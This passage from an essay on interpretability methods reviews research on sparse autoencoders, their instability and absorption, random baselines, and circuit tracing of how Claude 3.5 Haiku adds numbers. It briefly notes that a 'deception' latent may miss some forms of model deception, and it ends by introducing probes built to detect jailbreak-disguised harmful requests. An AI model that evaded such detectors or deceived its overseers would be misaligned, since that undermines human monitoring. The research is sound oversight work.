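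Removing the stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for the stable latents.

The unstable latents differed from run to run but fell in much the same region of activation space each time, so the runs had divided the same region differently. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents covered. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 break the first uniqueness condition because any direction in a plane is a combination of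 two others. Although the plane is real, the data therefore do not determine how to divide it into latents.

Dictionaries trained with ReLU and the original sparsity penalty had fewer than 1% unstable latents, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A latent that disappears with a new seed is suspect, but one that survives still needs other evidence, because a method can produce the same wrong result every time. For example, every seed would produce the merged latent for French contracts, just as principal component analysis produces the same waves whenever similarity falls with distance.

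### Einstein and the blue square

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small dictionary often splits into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. This might suggest that larger dictionaries show the same features in finer detail.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and transferred latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some transferred latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing the information they carried. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, and worked only as replacements for existing latents. Some of these replacements resembled several of the smaller dictionary's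 latents at once, which is the opposite of one latent splitting into several.

The sparsity penalty can cause this, just as it favoured a merged latent for French contracts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every combination. The penalty favours nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", although they contain no new information.

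Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. It split the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that latents can be split further, that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and that researchers should try several sizes.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete seems stronger than the evidence from decomposing the Einstein feature. A model might store Einstein as a single item and place it near scientists and Germany because similar words tend to follow all three. The decomposition describes where the Einstein direction lies, but we would need an intervention to show whether the model ever handles the parts separately.

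### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a real example of the gap in the hypothetical "French" latent, which stayed off for French contracts. In *A is for Absorption*, they studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, identifies the first letter of a word. They used labelled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for the latents whose directions were closest to the probe's.

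One latent clearly seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent's direction aligned with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the part that pointed along the probe's direction. The "short" latent had taken over a case that the general latent should have covered, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

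As in the French example, the cause is that activating one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. In artificial data with four features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared. They also found absorption in every dictionary they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones.

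The researchers could detect the missing case because they already knew which words start with S. Nobody has a similar list of every case in which a model deceives. A latent labelled "deception" could respond correctly to every example a researcher thought of and still miss a kind of deception that another latent had absorbed.

### Readable latents from networks that learned nothing

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose parameters were still random. Automatic labels for the resulting latents scored about as well as labels for latents from trained transformers.

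Feature discovery can find interpretable latents even in a random network because text is full of sparse patterns and the network preserves many of them. Each occurrence of "Tuesday" enters the network as the same list of numbers, so a latent can respond to the word even though the network has learned nothing about days. The label "Tuesday" would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

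Gerasimov and colleagues made a similar comparison between trained GPT-2 and a random copy. Labels for the random copy could again score highly, but a much smaller proportion of its latents was stable across seeds, a difference that label scores alone could easily have hidden.

Part of the problem is how researchers score labels. In a typical test, a language model reads the label and guesses which of 100 passages activate the latent. Fifty do, and the rest are random passages that don't. Random passages make the test easy. If a latent fires only on French contracts, the label "French text" will still score almost perfectly, because few of the random passages will be in French. The test would also rarely catch absorption, since a random passage is unlikely to contain the one word that the latent misses.

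*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general difficulty. Language models both write the labels and grade them, with no independent answer to check against. Labels from different models often contradict one another, and the same label can do well on one score and badly on another. As with the GPT-2 neurons, a low score may only mean that the labeller missed a pattern, such as a shared word ending or tone. Two latents may also divide one concept arbitrarily, and each will look fine when examined alone.

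Kim and colleagues built a tool that compares labels from three language models using three scores, then directs people to the doubtful cases. They treat agreement between the models as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do when several people code the same interview. This is reasonable, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

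Artificial data let researchers compare learned features with the true ones, which are unknown in a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. To help the sparse autoencoders, the researchers set both the number of latents and the average number active to the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

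They tested four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. Matryoshka trains a series of dictionaries, each containing the smaller ones. The researchers measured reconstruction quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

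In one version of the data, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. A dictionary can explain variance without recovering the features because 20 directions chosen from 3,200, at adjustable strengths, come fairly close to almost any point in a space of only 100 dimensions.

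The other version resembled real text, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A dictionary can score well while finding few of the features because some features are much more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies from a range in which the most common feature occurs about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The most common 8% of features then account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. As in the earlier Welsh example, giving a rare feature its own latent barely reduces the training loss. Once some latents have matched the common features, the other latents can approximate the remaining features without matching any particular one.

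Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation directly. It is slightly odd because it implies that a strict but somewhat false assumption worked better than a more accurate and flexible one. The true number of active features in these data varies, mostly between 15 and 25, which BatchTopK can accommodate and TopK can't.

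It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The features in the main test were independent, which Korznikov and colleagues say makes the task easier than a real one. But the test was also more crowded, which made it harder: 20 active features shared 100 dimensions, whereas 80 to 320 latents shared 2,304 in the language model they studied most. TopK's advantage is not confined to one data set, since it also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

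### Dictionaries frozen at random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues built null baselines by freezing or constraining parts of the sparse autoencoder during training. In one baseline, the latents' directions were fixed at random, and training could change only when the latents fired. In another, the encoder's weights were fixed at random, so training could change the latents' thresholds and directions but not the patterns they responded to. A softer baseline let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

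The researchers used four measures. Besides explained variance and label scores, they tested how well the single best latent could identify a concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. They also tested whether changing latents could edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. For BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, three of the measures came out as follows:

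| Dictionary | Explained variance | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the fourth measure, labels averaged 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft baseline. With a fixed random encoder, about 30% of labels still scored above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure and on identifying concepts.

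The paper describes the baselines as matching trained dictionaries, which is somewhat too strong. The soft baseline left about 45% more variance unexplained than trained dictionaries did. Across two models and three layers, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts, and 20 of 30 for editing facts. But the differences are small given that the baseline dictionaries are largely random.

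The soft baseline is also less random than it seems. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each latent can therefore turn a long way toward a real feature, while its encoder is free to learn when that feature occurs. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any of these latents reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is negligible, but a latent can be useful at a lower similarity. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for the same model, they counted latents as similar at 0.4.

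Fixed random directions have a similar weakness as a baseline for identifying concepts, because that test depends only on when a latent fires, and a dictionary with fixed directions could still learn that. The fixed random encoder is the fairest baseline here. It scored 0.64, partly because a search through 73,728 random patterns for the best match to "French" will probably find a decent one. Random gene sets predicted cancer survival for a different reason, but in both cases a score that seems impressive means little once it is compared with its baseline.

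The editing scores also could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones in the later Gemma layer or in Llama-3-8B. Each score averages how often the target fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in these two cases, and one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance in Llama's activations scored 0.49.

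Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders. That seems right for the frozen baselines. If a largely random dictionary scores well, a trained dictionary's high score is weak evidence that it found the model's features, though it may still have found them. The results on artificial data are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders themselves, because the features were known and three of the four designs missed most of them.

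After 5% of training, most directions in a JumpReLU dictionary had barely moved from their random starting points, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86. If directions stayed that close to their starting points throughout training, different seeds would give different dictionaries, but this can't be true of all latents. If two latents from different seeds turned toward the same feature while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, each would have a component of at most about 0.6 along that feature. Their similarity to each other would then be at most about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The GPT-2 latents that reappeared in nearly every run had similarities of at least 0.7, so training must have moved them much further.

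### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the best reply to these results. They propose that features really are atomic and that the observed instability is what one should expect from dictionaries that are too small. Their postulate is a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's representation of a text x, the columns of A are the directions of the atomic features, and z(x) gives their strengths, at most K of which are nonzero. Different sparse combinations of directions must also stay clearly distinguishable.

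Their first theorem extends the older uniqueness results to dictionaries of other sizes. If the data are rich enough, no dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer directions than A must sometimes use at least 2K features. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree", but would then need an awkward phrase for a tree on its own.

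Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. The recovery principle, the second main result, covers this case. It implies that a good dictionary of limited size will contain the most common atomic features in its training data, and that a larger one will contain more of them. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, making the dictionary four times larger only doubles the number of features guaranteed to be recovered. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than the guaranteed number.

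The principle also assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary and that the researcher has chosen the sparsity well. In the test with 3,200 known features, the true directions could have reconstructed the data exactly, but three of the four designs learned much worse dictionaries. The theory describes what the best dictionaries contain, so it can be correct even where training fails to find them.

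Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers so software can compare texts by meaning. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would have matches in every larger one. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, about 70% had such matches, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common latents were more likely to have them, as the theory implies. This test is more informative than a label score because dictionaries frozen at independent random directions would fail it almost completely.

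They also predicted that dictionaries trained on different texts would share latents. Across five data sets, between 26% and 59% of latents matched, while the share of matching directions from principal component analysis was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Some of the data sets overlapped, which should have raised some of these figures. But two of the pairs compared had no data sets in common, and one of those two separated Wikipedia-based texts from the rest.

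The third prediction was the riskiest. Earlier work suggested that general latents break up as dictionaries grow, but the theory implies that they should return once a dictionary has room for both the general feature and the specific ones. To check, Peng and colleagues looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the matches were best in the two largest dictionaries. The latent for words beginning with "a" showed the expected loss and return in the Gemini model:

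| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words it fired on | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the cases, but the general latent had recovered them by the largest size.

However, the smallest dictionaries could use only 32 latents per text, while the two largest could use 128. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They infer that absorption may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This fits their theory, which requires the right sparsity, but it means the table is not good evidence for the effect of size alone. Chanin and colleagues had varied both size and sparsity and doubted that tuning them could eliminate absorption, although their largest Gemma dictionaries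 had only about 65,000 latents.

The theory also suggests a different interpretation of the seed experiments. Peng and colleagues retrained three Gemini dictionaries with new seeds. The share of latents that matched fell from 92% at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768, much as Paulo and Belrose would expect. But the number that matched rose from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856. Both trends would appear if larger dictionaries captured more common features but the number of unreliable latents grew faster. Those latents are a problem for anyone who uses one large dictionary, because nothing in the dictionary itself distinguishes them from the rest.

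These tests are more convincing than another set of readable labels because the theory's predictions could have failed. The search for latents was still unsupervised, but researchers had little reason to expect a lost general latent to return before the theory predicted it. The predictions were mostly qualitative, though. The theory predicted only that "many" latents would persist, so we can't tell whether 70% is more or fewer than expected.

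Persistent latents might also reflect common patterns in the texts more than anything the models learned from them. Repeating the tests on an untrained embedding model would help separate the two. Stable latents collapsed in random GPT-2, which suggests that the results would be much weaker in that model, but GPT-2 is a different kind of model.

Embedding models may also be an unusually favourable case. Their training pushes them to arrange whole texts by meaning, whereas a language model's residual stream also carries intermediate results for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

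## Does a list of features explain what a model does?

Even if a dictionary came out the same with every seed, beat every random baseline and had a correct label on every latent, researchers might still not know how the model works. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a similar worry about brain research in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely.

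### Recording from a computer chip

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in Atari's early game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, or switches, accurately enough to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the transistors' activity as if it came from neurons.

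They knew that a good answer would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. It would also explain that the adding circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, while 186 transistors mattered to only one game. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because every game runs on the same processor and the program on the cartridge determines which game it plays. A transistor in an adding circuit may matter to one game only because that game needs a particular sum while starting up.

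Other transistors seemed to respond to brightness, switching more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain shade. Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they chose as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. Someone who labels a latent from the passages where it fires most could likewise mistake a correlation for the latent's role.

They also used non-negative matrix factorisation, the algorithm behind the mutational signatures, to break the activity of all the transistors into six components. They chose six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two components closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These labels are correct, but someone could know all of them without knowing that the chip fetches instructions or adds numbers.

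Jonas and Kording had the same kind of complete access that Kästner and Crook count on for neural networks, but it wasn't enough to explain what the system they simulated was doing. They had about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulation.

The machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux, quoted by a reader on Slashdot, objected that the 6502 is "about as different from a brain as it could be". Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is far smaller than a brain, has only one kind of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time. But one difference probably makes it harder to understand. A processor sends nearly every calculation through the same few circuits, so no transistor could be devoted to aliens or barrels. A language model has room for parts that deal mainly with French, so a label may be more useful there.

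The experiment also tested naive use of these methods, as Jonas and Kording say. They did not follow up their results with better experiments, and the simulated chip only started the games and never played them. They think that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The study shows that these methods can produce correct and plausible-looking results without getting close to a mechanism, but not that they can never lead to one. *A dynamical perspective* describes a similar situation in single-cell biology, where researchers have learned a great deal about development and disease but often lack a mechanistic account of how genes regulate one another.

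### Two models that agree on every prompt

A catalogue of latents mostly records associations, such as the text on which each latent fires. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models using a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the lowest rung, a researcher asks whether a latent tends to be active when the model refuses a request. On the middle rung, the researcher asks whether changing the latent changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, the researcher takes a single harmful request that the model obeyed and asks whether a particular change would have made it refuse. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders and automatic labels on the lowest rung, and experiments that switch off a circuit on the middle one. They complain that researchers often describe their results as though they came from a higher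 rung.

The gap between the rungs is more than a matter of caution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that associations generally do not determine what an intervention will do. A small example shows why. Let an activation consist of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and let a researcher have two prompts, with activations (1, 2) and (3, 2). Here are two possible ways for the rest of the model to turn the activation into an output:

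F = h₁

G = h₁ + 5(h₂ − 2)

F and G both give 1 on one prompt and 3 on the other, so any correlation or statistical test based on these prompts gives the same result for both. But if the researcher raises h₂ by 1, F stays the same and G rises by 5. Any other number could replace the 5, including a negative one, and G would still match the data, so the researcher can't tell from the data whether raising h₂ would raise or lower the output.

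The problem is that h₂ never varied. Guo and colleagues tested their interventions on groups of at most eleven similar prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more of the space, but they wouldn't help separate properties that always occur together in the text, like French and legal language in the earlier example.

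Directions that do vary can also mislead if they vary together. If two numbers in the activation are always equal and the model uses only one of them, a researcher who measures the other will wrongly expect it to have an effect. Geneticists have the same problem when a harmless variant is inherited with the one that causes a disease.

Researchers can use a language model's parameters to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. They can then predict the effect of a planned edit by multiplying the edit by the gradient. This takes only one extra pass through the network for each prompt.

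Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the open model Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by a statistical measure of association with the model's answers on questions about languages, then switched off two of them:

| Latent switched off | Rank by association | Size of the edit | Change predicted from the gradient | Actual change | Probability of "Turkish" |
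|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 34.9% |
| 102779 | 1 of 39 | 97 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 35.3% |
| 99439 | 23 of 39 | 24 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 40.3% |

The changes are in standardised units of log-probability. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the log-probability of the answer, "Turkish", although it altered the activations four times as much as removing the other latent did. Removing the other latent made "Turkish" more likely, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, using a rule that required a favourable result, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

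The wider test covered four models and tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When the researchers switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where anything changed. A probe, here a straight line fitted to the association between the latent's direction and the answer, was right in only 17–35%.

The figure for probes is worse than chance and needs careful interpretation. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt. If a latent is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong. They also tried probes that average over all the tokens, which mostly avoids this problem. Those probes' predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 34–54% of cases in three of the models, and in about 16% in the fourth. The contrast is therefore less extreme than in the headline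 numbers, but in most of the models the direction of an association still poorly predicted the direction of an effect.

Gradients have limits too, because they describe small changes. When the researchers pushed the activation to five times a latent's highest observed value, the predictions failed for most latents. The combined effect of several latents also doesn't always equal the sum of their individual effects. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradients for one set of ten latents implied that removing them all would make "Italian" more likely, but its probability fell from 62.2% to 59.3%.

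Even an accurate prediction of this kind shows only that a latent affects the answer, not what activated the latent or how other parts of the model use it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to supply those missing steps. They introduced the method that researchers later used to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in several languages. One of their own examples is the sum 36 + 59.

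Most layers of a transformer consist of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate these blocks. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. Replacing all the original blocks with the transcoder gives a second model, called the replacement model, whose latents people can try to label.

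The imitation is only moderately good. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts where the original was very confident. But a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each point. The corrections guarantee that the output matches exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

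They calculate an attribution graph from the corrected version. It contains the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the corrections and the possible answers, with links showing how much each contributes to the next. A link's strength is the earlier latent's activation times the weight of its connection to the later one. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to a latent is the sum of the strengths of the links leading into it.

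Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning algorithm keeps the latents and links that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the items and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of links.

The steps so far don't require a guess about how the model adds. Next, people have to label the latents and sort them into groups, such as those that respond to numbers ending in 6. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed. How they group latents depends partly on the claim they want to make about the mechanism, so this step introduces a local hypothesis.

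The latents for 36 + 59 form two parallel paths that together give 95. On one, latents for the rough size of each number lead to latents for a sum near 92. On the other, latents for the final digits 6 and 9 lead to latents for a sum ending in 5.

To test this account, the researchers returned to the original model and reversed the activation of one group at a time, again holding attention fixed. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the path for the last digit and left the path for rough size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 at the end. But suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would have given. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiments support the existence of separate paths much better than they support any precise rule for combining them.

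One part of the account comes close to an explanatory theory. Haiku has "lookup" latents that respond to a combination of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, before any latents respond to the sum itself. The researchers can derive why a step like this is necessary. The input to a latent that reads the two numbers directly is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, so

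input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A latent that detected sums of 5 would need a high input for both pairs on the left and a low input for both pairs on the right, which is impossible. So no latent of this kind can detect a sum in one step, whatever the training data. The derivation explains why the circuit has no such latent, while a list of its latents would show only that it has none.

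### How far to trust a trace

Addition is an unusually good case because the researchers could plot each latent's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, they made mistakes when they relied on passages of ordinary text. For example, they had thought that the lookup latent for 6 and 9 was a latent for sums ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first latent, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but they are not reliable enough to replace experiments.

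One layer after a change, its effects in the corrected replacement and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but the effects matched the original's slightly less well in direction and considerably less well in size, so a longer and more accurate list of features can be a worse guide to the mechanism.

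Part of the reason may be that the transcoder takes shortcuts. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapsed these repeated steps into one. This makes the graph easier to read, but inaccurate if the original model does work through those steps.

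Attention causes a bigger gap because the method takes it as given. Asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked the letter next to 1945. The graph traced the answer to a latent for the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option, which happened through attention. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

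The latents are often too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. This makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism, since each may contain different latents with the same function.

A graph of active latents can't explain an answer that depends on a latent being inactive. Haiku, for example, has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they had to suspect beforehand that familiarity mattered. They could add suspected latents to a graph by hand, but they acknowledge that this gives up some of the method's main advantage, that people can explore without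 a hypothesis.

### Judging one explanation against another

Interventions don't always single out one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research teams who studied the same small model on the same mathematical task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, although both had looked valid. To help choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

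Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the data. Falsifiability requires it to give predictions that could fail. An explanation unifies its subject if it connects observations that would otherwise seem separate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this for a given set of data as

log [ P(all the data) / (P(datum 1) × P(datum 2) × …) ]

where each probability is the one the explanation assigns. If an explanation implies that two events each happen half the time but always together, it gives the pair a probability of ½, compared with ¼ for two unrelated events. The score is log 2. An explanation that treats the events as unrelated scores zero.

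They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it would raise

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

People can make almost any theory fit the data by adding exceptions. Under the penalty for complexity, an exception has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that sparse autoencoders meet some of these standards but not others. Researchers already judge them by accuracy and a kind of simplicity, and can test the method's predictions on new text. But the method does little to unify findings, apart from using the same dictionary for every activation in a layer, and it appeals to no general laws. It is also fairly easy to adjust after the fact, since a researcher can add latents or let more of them fire at once if a dictionary fits badly. Some latents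 help reconstruct the activations but barely affect the model's output, so they can vary freely without making the account of its behaviour any worse.

With absorption, too, a label can describe a latent accurately without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Adding the exception to the label makes it more accurate but doesn't explain why the latent excludes those two cities.

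Circuits do better on cause and effect but also score poorly on unification and general laws. The account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 doesn't explain how it completes an acronym. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. Checking every possible input would also prove this, but it requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof without lowering the proven minimum much. Nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

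These ratings come from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own rubric. They measure what a method rewards, so a particular finding can be better than its method's score. The low mark for general laws is also slightly out of date, because Peng and colleagues have since used a general theory of features to derive testable predictions about dictionaries of different sizes. Their theory describes how a model stores features but explains little about how it computes with them.

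### Collecting beetles

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sharpest criticism is that cataloguing a model's features may be like naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. They accept that a science begins with observation, but they object to researchers who go on collecting and never build a theory.

The example works somewhat against its point, because Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who independently proposed natural selection, were both keen beetle collectors. Their theory had to account for patterns in where species live and how they resemble each other, and nobody could have noticed those patterns without extensive collecting. The omnigenic model grew out of genome-wide scans in much the same way.

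A catalogue can also be useful long before anyone explains it. In 1860 Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff discovered a new element, caesium, from unfamiliar lines in the spectrum of mineral water, although nobody knew why elements have lines at all. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the four visible lines of hydrogen, in nanometres:

wavelength = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

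Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of about 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres for hydrogen's visible lines, but Balmer could not explain why it worked. Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with a new model of the atom, 53 years after the discovery of caesium. Ayonrinde and Jaburi date mechanistic interpretability as a field from 2020, so it seems early to fault it for lacking a comparable theory.

This is a good defence of description, but it depends on the catalogue being reproducible. Balmer could look for a formula because anyone who measured hydrogen carefully found the same lines in the same places. Many of a dictionary's entries change with the random seed or the number of latents, so a pattern among them might come from the dictionary instead of the model. Researchers who want their catalogues to lead to a theory would probably learn more by finding the entries that persist across methods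 than by adding new ones.

The addition circuit is encouraging because studies using other methods found similar mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar rules of thumb for arithmetic by studying individual neurons. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and also found that models track rough size and final digits separately. However, some of the circuit's latents respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which Kantamneni and Tegmark's description doesn't account for.

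## What has unsupervised discovery found that nobody was looking for?

Unsupervised discovery is worth the effort mainly if it finds something nobody would have thought to look for. Researchers who already suspect that a model tracks final digits can test that directly, without a dictionary of millions of latents.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use this point to explain the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. They argue that sparse autoencoders have done well at discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline, but have disappointed when researchers started with a known concept, such as when detecting texts about dogs or making a model flatter its users less.

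A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but an editor may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. A search can therefore succeed by this standard without finding any concept that is new to people.

### When researchers know what they want

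In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a test with discouraging results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

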